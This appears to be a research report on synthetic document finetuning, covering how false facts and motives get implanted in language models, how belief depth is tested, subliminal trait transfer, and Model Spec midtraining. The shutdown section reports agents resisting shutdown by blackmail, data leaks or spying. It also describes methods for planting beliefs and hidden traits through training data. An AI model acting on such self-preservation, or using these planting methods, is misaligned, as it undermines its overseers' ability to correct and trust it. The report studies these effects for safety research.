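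A model can learn a claim from a document that denies it, which Mayne and colleagues (2026) call negation neglect. A plausible explanation is that the model learns to predict every token, and "cakes should never bake at 450°F" differs from the opposite advice by a single word. If a page opens with a warning that the rest is false, the model is still trained to predict hundreds of tokens describing the false world in detail. For the warning to work, what the model learns from it has to change how the model later uses what it learned from the rest of the page.

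Slocum and colleagues also varied the source of the claim. Documents that cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all produced about the same level of belief. Unlike a human reader, the models apparently did not discount claims from unknown institutes. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief somewhat, but that edit also made the documents more generic.

A corpus written to teach good behaviour can also describe bad behaviour many times, for example by repeating "the assistant never hides a fault from a customer". In preliminary experiments, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents discussing Claude's tendency to reward hack, without showing examples of it, can raise or lower the behaviour (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). To measure the effect of denial directly, an experimenter could train one model on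 documents that assert a claim, a second on documents that deny it, and a third on documents about the same subject that omit it. If the second model accepts the claim more often than the third, the denials have taught it the claim.

### Three tests of belief depth

Wang and colleagues say that a model believes a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts. A model can act on a claim in some contexts but not in others. After training on documents about a false cubic law of gravity, Claude 3.5 Haiku used that law to solve physics problems, but it chose the real law when it was shown descriptions of both and asked which was true.

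*Believe It or Not* measures this unevenness as belief depth, which has three parts. The first is whether the model uses the claim in related reasoning. The tester sets a task whose result depends on the claim, without mentioning it. For the cakes, the model might write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, or estimate a bakery's yearly maintenance budget. The budget is the furthest from the claim, because the model has to reason from baking temperature to oven life and then to repair costs.

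The second part tests whether the model holds to the implanted claim when challenged. In one version, the tester tells the model that it has just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, the model has to find the errors in a text that contains the implanted claim. In a third, a second language model argues against the claim over four turns, pointing out the contradictions it causes.

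Slocum and colleagues also challenged the beliefs of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by having it think for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, and found almost no effect. Wang and colleagues had concluded that models recover the truth more easily when they can reason about it, but their test also showed the model a full description of the true account, which may have mattered more than the reasoning.

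The third part is internal resemblance to genuine knowledge. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. Wang and colleagues built theirs from 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between Spanish and English. If *h* is the list of activations for a statement, the probe's direction is

*w* = (average *h* over true statements) − (average *h* over false statements),

and the probe classifies a new statement as true if the product *w* · *h* is high enough. Since translations have nothing to do with cakes, a high score for "cakes bake at 450°F" suggests that the model represents the statement in the way it represents true statements generally.

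In a stricter version, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a single 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and collected 20 more facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics to separate true statements from false ones, tested it on the remaining topic, and repeated this for every topic. If the probe classifies an implanted falsehood as true, no simple marker of falsehood that works across topics distinguishes that falsehood from a true claim. The implanted true claims serve as a control, because without them the probe could succeed by detecting text from synthetic documents.

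### Results by method and by plausibility

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B by prompting, model editing and SDF. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and used the most effective one. For model editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes particular weights to replace one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F.

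| Method | Use in related reasoning | Resistance to challenge | Ordinary truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Good, except for egregious claims | Poor | Usually reads the claim as true |
| Model editing | Poor | Poor | Seldom reads the claim as true |
| SDF | Good, except for egregious claims | Good, except for some egregious claims | Usually reads the claim as true |

Comparing against prompting shows which tests a model can pass after only a shallow change. A prompted model used the claims in its reasoning and satisfied the ordinary probe, but often abandoned the claims in debate. Passing either of the first two tests is therefore weak evidence that training has changed what a model believes. Testing whether the model keeps the claims when challenged distinguishes SDF from prompting much better.

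Results for SDF depended heavily on how plausible the claim was before training.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held | Missed every claim |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held | Missed three of five |
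| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held | Detected |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Detected |

The first row overstates the effect of the documents. The true events were often surprising, so the untrained model already found many of the false versions more likely. As with any matched control, the experimenter should subtract the untrained model's score before attributing the result to the documents. The judge model also affected these rates by skipping responses that fitted neither account. On some questions about recent events, the untrained model refused to answer about half the time, compared with 20% for the trained one.

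Detection by the stricter probe does not prove that the model disbelieves a statement either. Slocum and colleagues found that one such probe responded partly to whether a statement seemed hypothetical or unusual. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may have been detecting their style.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes a newer method meant to avoid a separate training run for each claim. The researchers trained one model on documents about thousands of claims and put the relevant claim in a special tag before each document, hoping the model would then believe whatever the tag contained. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions about claims absent from training, the share of responses that met this standard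 rose from 9% for the original Qwen3-8B to 86% after training on 10,000 claims. When challenged, the model still abandoned the claim more often than models trained on a single claim did.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answers that followed the claim and never mentioned the tag, even in its written reasoning. The belief rate rose again. But as they point out, the model could have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim any more than before. They therefore used a measure they had not trained on, decoding the models' activations into words and counting terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were frequent when the original model read a false claim and rare when the trained models did. An experimenter who trains a model on a belief test needs another such test that is not used in training.

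The post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates some of Wang and colleagues' work, argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies and perhaps no single belief to measure, so the central problem is choosing a metric. The gravity result supports this view. An experimenter should report each test separately and give most weight to the one closest to the behaviour under study. If the final experiment has an agent carry out tasks, whether the model uses the claim in tasks matters more than whether it defends the claim in debate.

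### Telling recall of wording from knowledge of a fact

Belief depth compares an implanted claim with genuine knowledge, but it does not measure how much of the model's performance comes from the documents' wording or style. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset for measuring this and distinguishes three kinds of memorisation. Verbatim memorisation reproduces a text's exact words, factual memorisation preserves its content in different words, and stylistic memorisation keeps its form, such as its formatting and favourite phrases, with different content. Factual memorisation in this sense is closer to what this report calls knowing a fact.

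Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o invent 100 events and outline each one, with made-up people, places and dates. The model then turned each outline into news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts, and wrote questions about them. The researchers had it answer each question with and without the source text, and kept for their tests only the questions it could not answer without the text.

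Verbatim memory is simple to measure. The tester gives the model the beginning of a document and checks whether it produces the last 50 tokens exactly. To separate the other two, Kirchenbauer and colleagues divided the data in three ways.

| Held back from training | What the trained model has seen | What a gain on the held-back material suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Some documents about each event | The same events in the same styles | Knowledge of the facts, the style or both |
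| All documents in one style | The same events in other styles | Knowledge that does not depend on one style |
| All documents about a third of the events | Other events in the same styles | Learning of style and general patterns, since the facts are new |

For the third division, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on batches with 5% fictional documents and 95% web text, then gave it multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.3% (13.4 points) on events in the training data, and from 30.5% to 43.4% (12.9 points) on events the model had never encountered. Based on the published counts, the half-point difference between these gains has a standard error of about 1.7 points if the questions are independent, so the experiment provides no clear evidence that the model learned any particular fact.

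Faults in the questions explain some of the gain. The phrase "Western and Eastern" appeared as a wrong option in almost a third of them, and the untrained model often chose it. Training on the documents taught the model to rank it lower, even in questions about unfamiliar events. Events may also have overlapped more than intended, although counts of shared names and words did not explain the gain. A tester without the held-back events would have seen a 13-point gain, confirmed that a model trained only on web text showed no such gain, and concluded that the document-trained model had learned the facts.

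The same problem can arise with dispositions. A model trained on stories about honest shop assistants may learn what sort of answer the stories tend to reward, and so improve on any question the same generator writes in the same style. Comparing it with a control model trained on stories with the same style and structure, but in which honesty never comes up, would reveal this.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also found the opposite pattern, with strong verbatim memory but weaker factual knowledge. Models trained only on the outlines, which list the facts plainly, soon predicted the outlines almost perfectly but improved least on the questions. There were far fewer outlines than documents, so these models saw each one many more times, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of plain lists from that of repetition. Repetition had a clear effect elsewhere. When fictional text made up 50% or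 100% of each batch, the models memorised it from the start, and their predictions for held-back documents never improved. Replay data may therefore do more than preserve general abilities, because it slows the repetition of the designed text.

### Documents compared with question-and-answer pairs

Instead of documents, an experimenter could use conversations in which an assistant answers well to teach the same lesson. *Alignment midtraining for animals* compares the two using compassion for animals, a value that developers seldom address in post-training. The documents are institutional reports and policy papers in which competent organisations routinely consider animal welfare, with no instruction to the reader to care about animals. In the conversations, one AI plays a user whose question allows an uncompassionate answer, and another AI gives a compassionate one.

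The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on each kind of text and asked them 26 questions about farming, wildlife, research and fictional species. The model trained on 3,000 documents scored 77%, and the one trained on conversations scored 40%. Training on the documents also increased the model's compassion towards humans, whom the documents never discussed, without worsening its results on standard safety or capability tests.

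This is a large difference, but the format may not have caused it. As is usual with conversations, the researchers trained only on the assistant's replies, which averaged 74 tokens. The conversation model therefore learned from about 0.19 million tokens, whereas the document model learned from 5.12 million, 27 times as many. The researchers acknowledge that they are comparing whole training methods. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also wrote the documents and graded the answers, so it might have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own writing.

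Slocum and colleagues found that teaching a model false facts through conversations produced weaker belief than teaching them through documents when they trained only on the assistant's replies. When they also trained on the user's messages, conversations worked as well as documents. Much of the apparent advantage of documents for teaching facts may therefore come from training on all of the text. Nobody has shown the same for values. A fair test would teach one value in both formats and match the number of tokens the model learns to predict.

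The model trained on the documents about animals lost its advantage after further training on 5,000 samples of ordinary, unrelated instruction data. The paper also describes the gain as surviving conventional fine-tuning, but at best that could be true only with less training than this. Companies use far more unrelated data, although they could also use more documents about the value they want to teach.

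Implanted facts have proved more durable. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on mathematical reasoning after the synthetic documents, and belief in the implanted facts did not fall. Facts may last longer than values, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. Wang and colleagues typically used 40,000 documents per claim, and training on mathematics gives a model little reason to change what it believes about cakes. General instruction data trains an assistant in how to respond to people, which is close to what a test of compassion measures. An experimenter should choose the later training with this in mind, since unrelated mathematics is a weak test of whether a way of responding will last. Model Spec midtraining, described in the next section, tries to influence the results of later training more directly, by teaching a model the reasons for its intended behaviour before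 fine-tuning.

### What the experimenter does not control

The base model's existing beliefs affect what it learns from the documents. Before training the model on them, Slocum and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about their 24 false claims, each with a true and a false option. The probability it gave to the false option predicted how well SDF would later work, with an *r*² of almost 0.6 on most tests. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were a weaker predictor.

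Experimenters can easily take this measurement before training a model on a factual claim. A disposition is harder to measure, because no single question shows how inclined the model already was to tell customers about faults. The model may already have been trained on thousands of similar stories, and a matched control cannot show how the same documents would affect a model that had not. Repeating the experiment on base models from several developers gives some idea of how much this earlier training matters, and using a model family with open training data lets the experimenter search for earlier text on the subject.

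Generated text can also carry traits of the model that wrote it. Some are visible, such as a cheerful tone or a habit of recommending caution, and any model can pick them up. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports that the choice of generator substantially affected the trained model. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found a less visible form of transfer, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a model a preference for an animal, such as owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed everything but the numbers from the output, then fine-tuned a second model on it. The second model came to prefer the same animal.

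The transfer generally failed when the teacher, which wrote the numbers, and the student, which trained on them, came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. If the teacher and student start with identical parameters and the teacher takes a small training step towards a trait, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters in a similar direction, whatever the outputs are about. The numbers therefore did not need to contain a hidden message that a reader could find, and filtering them by meaning would not have removed the effect.

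This kind of transfer is most likely when the generator and the trained model share a base. Slocum and colleagues had Claude models write documents for Llama, so transfer was unlikely. Wang and colleagues used Claude to revise documents for training Claude 3.5 Haiku, which makes transfer more likely if the models had a common base. In a study of honesty, a generator with the same base as the trained model could pass on its own honesty through stories about any subject. The simplest precaution is to use a generator from another family. Training a control model on documents from the same generator also helps, because both models then receive the generator's traits. This control may not help if the generator behaves differently when it writes about honesty, so the experimenter should also repeat the main comparison with a second generator.

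Wang and colleagues compared real articles with synthetic documents about the same events, all of which happened after the model's training data ended. With the number of tokens matched, the two taught the model about equally well. This offers some reassurance about generated text in general, but the documents covered true news stories, and no comparable test exists for stories meant to teach a disposition.

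## Testing which motive a model learned from ambiguous examples

SDF can plant a motive as well as a fact, if the documents describe assistants who act for a particular reason. To test whether the motive later guides the model, experimenters fine-tune it on ambiguous examples, where two or more motives lead to the same action. For example, a shop assistant tells a customer that a heater is faulty, and the customer buys a more expensive one out of gratitude. The assistant was honest and also made a bigger sale. A model trained on 500 such stories might become honest or merely keen to sell, and more stories of the same kind would not reveal which.

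### Examples that fit two motives

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a simple case of a model learning the wrong goal from ambiguous training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, so collecting the coin and going to that spot required the same movements. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines this kind of ambiguity formally. Write *S* for the set of training situations, and *U* and *U*′ for two goals. The training is ambiguous between the goals if, for every situation *σ* in *S*,

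Opt(*U*, *σ*) = Opt(*U*′, *σ*),

where Opt is the set of best ways to act for a given goal. Success in such training cannot favour either goal, so something else has to decide which one the model learns. It might be the goal that is easier to learn, or the one that fits better with what the model learned earlier.

Experimenters can test whether earlier training documents determine which motive a model learns from ambiguous examples. They train one copy of the model on documents that present one motive, another on documents that present the other, and a third on unrelated text. They then fine-tune all three copies on the same ambiguous examples and test them in situations where the motives require different actions. Since the examples are identical, any difference in behaviour must come from the documents or from chance variation between training runs.

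*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) used an early version of this design. The researchers fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on data that fitted both a linguistic rule and a surface feature, then tested it on data where the two conflicted. They also added small amounts of training data that fitted only the linguistic rule. A model that needed less of this data to adopt the rule had a stronger existing preference for such rules. Researchers can measure the strength of a planted motive in the same way, by how much contrary data it takes to change a model's behaviour.

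### Two explanations for liking cream cheese

In 2026, Chloe Li and colleagues introduced Model Spec midtraining. A model spec is a developer's written description of how its model should behave. Their method trains a model on documents about the spec, such as memos, blog posts and case studies, then fine-tunes it on examples of that behaviour.

The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes the simplest experiment by Li and colleagues. They first trained two identical models on documents that explained the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese but not Brie de Meaux. One model's documents explained the preferences by pro-American values, and the other's by affordability. They then fine-tuned both models on those preferences. Afterwards, the first model leaned towards pro-American positions on policy questions, while the second preferred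 accessible products in areas such as art and fashion.

Recall of the cheese examples cannot explain this, since both models had the same ones. But the documents discussed American values at length, so they may have changed the first model's opinions without any help from the cheese. Baines and colleagues tried to separate these effects in six models from different developers. They trained versions of each model with and without the documents, and with and without the cheese examples, and calculated

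*I* = *T*(both) − *T*(examples only) − *T*(documents only) + *T*(neither),

where *T* is the strength of the trait in later tests. *I* is positive if the documents and examples together do more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives pro-American answers 40% of the time with neither, 55% with only the documents, 42% with only the examples and 60% with both. Comparing the two models fine-tuned on cheese shows an effect of 18 points. The documents would have produced 15 of those points anyway, so *I* is only 3 points.

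Of the twelve values of *I* (six models, two motives), six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Mistral Nemo had the largest *I* for affordability (0.20) but only 0.01 for American values. Llama had the largest *I* for American values (0.16) and a slightly negative one for affordability.

Even a clearly positive value can be misleading. OLMo's was 0.09 for American values, yet the version with both documents and examples was less pro-American than the version with documents alone. The value was positive because the cheese examples lowered pro-American sentiment even more in the model without the documents. The examples had not brought out the planted motive at all. Li and colleagues had not released all the data and scoring code, so Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct parts of the method. They also ran each condition only once. Their results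 therefore show that the effect is unreliable across models but do not refute the original result for the model Li and colleagues used.

### From conversations to agents facing shutdown

The main safety experiment tested whether the documents help good behaviour carry over from conversations to agents. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes the procedure for producing the conversations, which it reuses to train models on 66 separate values. A language model lists 100 subjects on which a value might matter, writes realistic user questions about each, and answers them with the spec in its system prompt. These examples show the desired behaviour directly, so they are less ambiguous than the cheese preferences, but they leave open how the model should behave in very different situations.

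In the tests, an agent learns that it is about to be shut down and can try to prevent this by blackmail, leaking data or spying. The table shows how often two models took a harmful action. Each cell gives the published rate, followed by the rate that Baines and colleagues found when they retested the same models.

| Training | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 54% / 51% | 68% / 67% |
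| Example conversations with written reasoning | 14% / 14% | 48% / 48% |
| Documents about the spec, then the same kind of examples | 7% / 11% | 5% / 3% |

The middle row is the right baseline for judging the documents. It corresponds to deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains models to reason about a spec before they answer. The documents made a very large difference for Qwen2.5, but for Qwen3 the examples had already produced most of the improvement. In the second set of tests, the documents lowered Qwen3's rate by only about 3 points.

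Li and colleagues also varied the documents. According to The Decoder, the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value; it was not enough for both to appear in the same training data. Specs that explained the values behind their rules worked better than lists of rules, and concrete guidance worked better than broad principles such as behaving like an ethical human. With rules alone, models sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify harm, for example by treating their own deletion as the kind of irreversible action the rule was meant to prevent.

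These variations suggest that the explanation matters, and that the model learns more than which words occur together. The models' written reasoning is weaker evidence. After training on the documents, the models wrote about accepting their impermanence and being biased towards self-preservation, but they could have learned to write this without it affecting their behaviour. Li and colleagues did not test the method against reinforcement learning, and they studied only one kind of misalignment.

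### One dispatch decision

Baines and colleagues designed the invented shipping trade to make the two motives easier to separate. An AI clerk assigns a trading run to one of several crews. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if its skill at least matches the run's difficulty, it has completed fewer than three runs that week, and it has any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year. Ties go to the crew with the longest wait since its last run, then the most deferrals that quarter, then the lowest registry rank. None of these rules depends on price. A clerk who wants profit simply chooses the crew with the lowest total quote.

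In one training example, someone on a night shift at a harbour office asks for a crew for run R328. The run needs three sailors for five days, has a difficulty of 4 and requires skill in tide timing, which all five crews have. Each quote is the sum of a mobilisation fee, a daily rate for 15 sailor-days and a supplement for that specialty.

| Crew | Skill | Mobilisation | 15 sailor-days | Supplement | Total in coins |
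|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 40 | 300 | 65 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 235 | 225 | 50 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 245 | 450 | 100 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 245 | 525 | 45 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 105 | 675 | 110 | 890 |

Kest is the only crew with enough skill and is also the cheapest, so either motive would lead to choosing Kest. The example answer assigns the run to Kest without giving a reason.

Raising Kest's rate from 20 coins a day to 44 would turn this into a test. Its total would be 765, or 1.5 times Uvara's, so a clerk following the charter would still choose Kest, but one seeking profit would choose Uvara. The higher rate is invented, but in the real tests the crew required by the charter also cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest one on average.

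This works only if the charter always gives a definite answer. In an early version, it sometimes left several crews tied, and the models then chose the cheapest. A model could therefore follow the charter and save money with the same choice, so the choice didn't show which motive it had learned. Baines and colleagues discovered the fault by testing a model they had already trained, and recommend writing simple tests for easy cases in advance.

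A planning model that was given neither rule generated a title, audience and summary for each document. Another model then wrote the document twice, once for a world where clerks follow the charter and once for a world where they maximise profit. The two sets therefore covered the same situations in the same formats, and each contained about 47.5 million tokens. Training made four passes through a set, which gives the 190 million tokens mentioned earlier. The researchers discarded any document that contained a crew or port name reserved for the tests. The charter documents also did not deliberately mention the profit rule to reject it, which reduced the risk that a model would learn the rule from its denial.

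### How 164 examples changed the result

The table shows what GLM-4.5-Air did when the motives conflicted. In each cell, the first figure is how often it chose the charter's crew and the second is how often it chose the cheapest crew. In the remaining cases, it chose a third crew or gave an unreadable answer.

| Documents | All examples ambiguous | 164 favour the cheapest crew | 164 favour the charter |
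|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% / 7% | 13% / 82% | 92% / 5% |
| Profit | 5% / 92% | 0% / 62% | 38% / 46% |
| Unrelated text | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% | 77% / 9% |

When all 8,192 examples were ambiguous, the documents largely determined which motive the model followed. The profit model's choices of the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46% when 164 examples (2%) favoured the charter, which parallels the charter model's fall from 90% to 13% mentioned earlier. Baines and colleagues conclude that a tiny amount of conflicting data can override the planted motive.

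The control models support this conclusion for the charter but not for profit. The charter documents raised charter choices over the control by 53 points with only ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points with conflicting examples. The profit documents raised choices of the cheapest crew by 37 points in both cases (92% against 55% with ambiguous examples, and 46% against 9% with conflicting ones), because the conflicting examples lowered both models' figures by the same amount. The paper's text describes the model trained on the profit documents as following the charter after the conflicting examples, but it still chose the cheapest crew more often.

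The paper treats the GLM profit model's resistance as the one significant exception, and that result comes from a single run. In Gemma 3 27B, the effect of the profit documents fell from 37 points to 6. Training on over five times as much text about the charter also did little to protect the charter motive. After a billion tokens, GLM chose the charter's crew 89% of the time with ambiguous examples and 17% with the conflicting ones.

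The 2% figure also understates the importance of the conflicting data. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives, so they gave the model no reason to prefer either. The 164 conflicting examples all favoured the cheapest crew, so a model that always chose the cheapest crew would get every example right, while one that always followed the charter would get those 164 wrong. A new human clerk who read the same examples might reasonably conclude that the employer wanted cheap crews.

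Whether this counts as a failure therefore depends on what the 164 examples represent. The model responded as it should if they are deliberate corrections by the developer, but learned too much from them if they are mistakes. Another version was closer to ordinary messy data, with 80% of the examples ambiguous, 10% favouring the charter and 10% favouring the cheapest crew. This mix also removed most of the documents' effect, which is harder to defend as a sensible response to correction.

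As described earlier, questioning the charter model did not reveal the change, even with questions such as whether to honour a fairness policy when another supplier was cheaper. The change was clear in the task itself, especially as the charter's crew became more expensive. With only ambiguous examples, the model kept choosing that crew as the price rose, but with the conflicting examples it became much less likely to do so.

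In tests on Gemma 3 27B, only a full description of the charter in the prompt significantly restored the motive. Telling the model that it was an AI dispatcher, or that it should follow the charter, produced no significant improvement.

### Balancing the model's prior preferences

A base model may lean towards one of the motives before it sees the documents. If a control model chose the charter's crew 95% of the time, charter documents could hardly raise the rate, so they would seem to have no effect.

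Baines and colleagues corrected for this by adjusting the price ranges until the control model chose each side about equally often. Raising the cost of the charter's crew strengthens the profit motive, and lowering the cost weakens it, without any change to the charter. Very small price differences did not work, because models then failed to pick out the cheapest crew reliably. In the honesty experiment, the experimenter could adjust the shop assistant's commission in the same way, until the control model disclosed the fault in about half of the tests.

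No single set of prices makes every model choose evenly between the charter's crew and the cheapest one. After ambiguous examples, the control version of Gemma 3 27B chose the charter's crew 43% of the time and the cheapest 47%, a nearly even split. The control version of Gemma 3 12B chose the charter's crew 22% of the time and the cheapest 69%. Each model therefore needs its own control, because comparing the charter models with each other would mix the effect of the documents with the preferences of the base models.

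The control models also give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. Baines and colleagues trained four control versions of Gemma 3 27B on different amounts of ordinary text. From least text to most, the models chose the charter's crew 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of the time. These rates do not rise or fall steadily with the amount of text, so much of the 17-point spread may come from chance differences between runs. A 10-point gap between two single runs is therefore weak evidence, even though each rate comes from 3,000 decisions.

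### Rules that the examples never used

Developers also hope that documents can teach behaviour that no fine-tuning example demonstrates. To test this, Baines and colleagues described all seven of the charter's clauses for choosing a crew in the documents, but wrote fine-tuning examples in which only five affected the choice. The two held-out clauses were the weekly limit on runs and the tie-break by deferrals. For this test, every fine-tuning example followed the charter even when another crew was cheaper.

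Suppose two qualifying crews have made the same number of runs this year and waited equally long. The first has four deferrals and the second has one, but the second has the better registry rank. A model that learned only the demonstrated clauses would ignore the deferrals and choose the second crew, while a model that applies the whole charter would choose the first.

The control models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, so the examples alone were enough to teach them. On the two held-out rules, charter documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The GLM result is fairly good evidence that the model learned something from the documents beyond what the examples taught, though it still got almost half of these decisions wrong. The increase in Gemma is small enough to be chance.

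Some of this improvement may have come from practice rather than from understanding the charter. Half of the documents worked through a case with named crews and figures and chose a crew at the end, much as the tests required. Baines and colleagues replaced such documents about the two held-out rules with an equal amount of general description, and they report that this reduced the benefit "by a factor of" 0.73 in GLM and 0.35 in Gemma 3 27B. These figures could be the shares lost or the shares that remained, so GLM's gain of 34 points may have fallen to about 9 or to about 25.

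A related experiment on Gemma 3 12B gave a clearer result. The researchers removed the worked cases for every clause, then fine-tuned the model on ambiguous examples. The full set of documents had raised charter choices from 22% to 65%, but the descriptive documents alone raised them only to 37%, about a third of the original gain. The descriptive documents still contained some cases, such as a memo explaining that a clerk cannot move on to registry rank if one crew has three deferrals and another has one. The gain might have been smaller without such illustrations.

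If most of the benefit requires documents that demonstrate the decision, the model may be learning a procedure from similar examples rather than acquiring a disposition. A developer who wants a model to behave well in situations that nobody can demonstrate needs descriptions to work without demonstrations.

### Reinforcement learning in place of examples

To compare fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, Baines and colleagues needed a model that could already reason well, so they used a method they call grafting. They trained the base version of a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on the documents, calculated how its parameters had changed, and added those changes to the public assistant version.

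They then rewarded the model for correct assignments in ambiguous cases. Without written reasoning, both the charter model and its control preferred the cheapest crew. This is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which the benefit of the charter documents was 8% after reinforcement learning and 34% after ordinary fine-tuning. But for fine-tuning, the full results table gives 40% for the charter model and 20% for the control, a difference of 20 points. The control was also trained on only 50 million tokens, compared with 190 million for the charter model. Switching to reinforcement learning may therefore reduce the benefit by less than the main comparison suggests.

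When the model could reason in writing, the charter documents gave a moderate benefit before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one afterwards. In its reasoning, the charter model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases that appeared only in the documents, and then chose the cheapest anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

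One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, as long as it earns a reward. Before this training, the charter version of Gemma 4 chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the crew specified by the charter (32% against 26%). In ambiguous cases both choices earn the reward, so training could reinforce the more common one. An experimenter could test this by changing the prices so that the model chooses the charter's crew more often than the cheapest one before training.

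### Correct programs that avoided the rules

The second setting is Python 4, an invented version of the Python programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons, lists are numbered from one, and functions cannot return values. Baines and colleagues wrote documents about these and other rules, then fine-tuned models on working programs that used four of them. Four more rules appeared only in the documents. One lets programmers multiply lists as matrices with the symbol @, and another requires words such as AND to be in capitals.

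With more documents and fine-tuning, models solved more programming problems, including ones whose reference solutions used the held-out rules, which the models had only read about. But when the researchers inspected the programs, they found that nearly all of them worked around those rules. For example, a model would multiply two matrices by a longer method instead of using @. The programs were correct and showed that the models could program in Python 4, but they were not evidence that the models had adopted the held-out rules.

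The same mistake is possible in a test of honesty. A model that reports a company's true income on a loan application may do so only because the income is high enough to get the loan. Its correct answer doesn't show that it would also report the true income if that were too low.

Baines and colleagues therefore wrote new problems that each tested only one rule. The table shows how often models used the held-out rules after different amounts of fine-tuning.

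| Model | No fine-tuning on programs | 256 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 75% | 68% | 50% |

Control models without the documents used these rules about 1% of the time or less, so the documents had clearly taught the rules. Fine-tuning then made the models use the rules less, although GLM's use of the demonstrated rules rose from 76% to 91%. The training programs did not break the held-out rules, since they contained no cases where those rules applied. But a model that sees hundreds of programs without @ may learn that programs of this kind don't contain it, so leaving a rule out of the examples may discourage the model from using it.

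The change varied by rule, which a single average would not show. In GLM, use of AND in capitals fell from 65% to 22%, while writing large numbers with underscores became slightly more common.

Reinforcement learning gave a somewhat different result. The researchers grafted the Python 4 documents onto a Gemma 4 assistant with 31 billion parameters, fine-tuned it briefly, and then rewarded it for programs that ran correctly. Its use of the held-out rules increased but levelled off at around 20%, while its use of the demonstrated rules passed 70%. It still solved most of the held-out problems by working around the rules. The grafted model had used hardly any of the rules before fine-tuning, so its use of them had less room to fall than that of the models in the table.

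### Why the two studies disagree about robustness

Both studies found that documents can change what a model learns from later examples, but their results differ on how well this effect holds when some of the examples contradict the documents. Li and colleagues reported that Model Spec midtraining made models resistant to such examples. Baines and colleagues repeated the test, replacing some of the good example conversations with ones that violated the spec.

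In Qwen2.5, the rate of harmful actions rose from 6% with no conflicting examples to 31% when 2% of the examples conflicted. When 20% conflicted, it reached 67%, the same rate as the ordinary assistant. Qwen3 was more resistant and did not return to its original rate until 80% of the examples conflicted.

The original study's curve was much flatter, but it started at a rate of about 50% for the Qwen2.5 model trained on the documents with no conflicting examples. The study's main results gave 5% for the same condition, and Baines and colleagues measured 3% in the model that Li and colleagues had released. A model that starts at 50% has little room to get worse before it reaches the ordinary assistant's 68%, so the flat curve is poor evidence of resistance.

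The documents still helped at every level of conflicting examples that Baines and colleagues tested. With 2% conflicting examples, Qwen2.5 took harmful actions 31% of the time with the documents and 65% without them. This 34-point gap is much larger than the 8-point effect that remained from the charter documents in GLM. The other 98% of the examples may explain the difference, because they showed the model following its spec in the shutdown experiment but fitted both motives in the dispatch experiment. A planted motive may survive some contrary data if most of the examples support it, but not if they are merely consistent with it. The experiments also differed in their models, documents and tests, so this remains a guess until someone varies the proportion of supporting examples within one setting.

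Most of the evidence against robustness comes from single training runs. Baines and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning stage several times for Gemma 3 12B, using a small quantity of documents, but repeating the document stage for the larger models would have cost too much. Chance probably doesn't explain the fall from 90% to 13%, and two Gemma models showed a similar fall. Chance could more easily explain the smaller differences on held-out rules.

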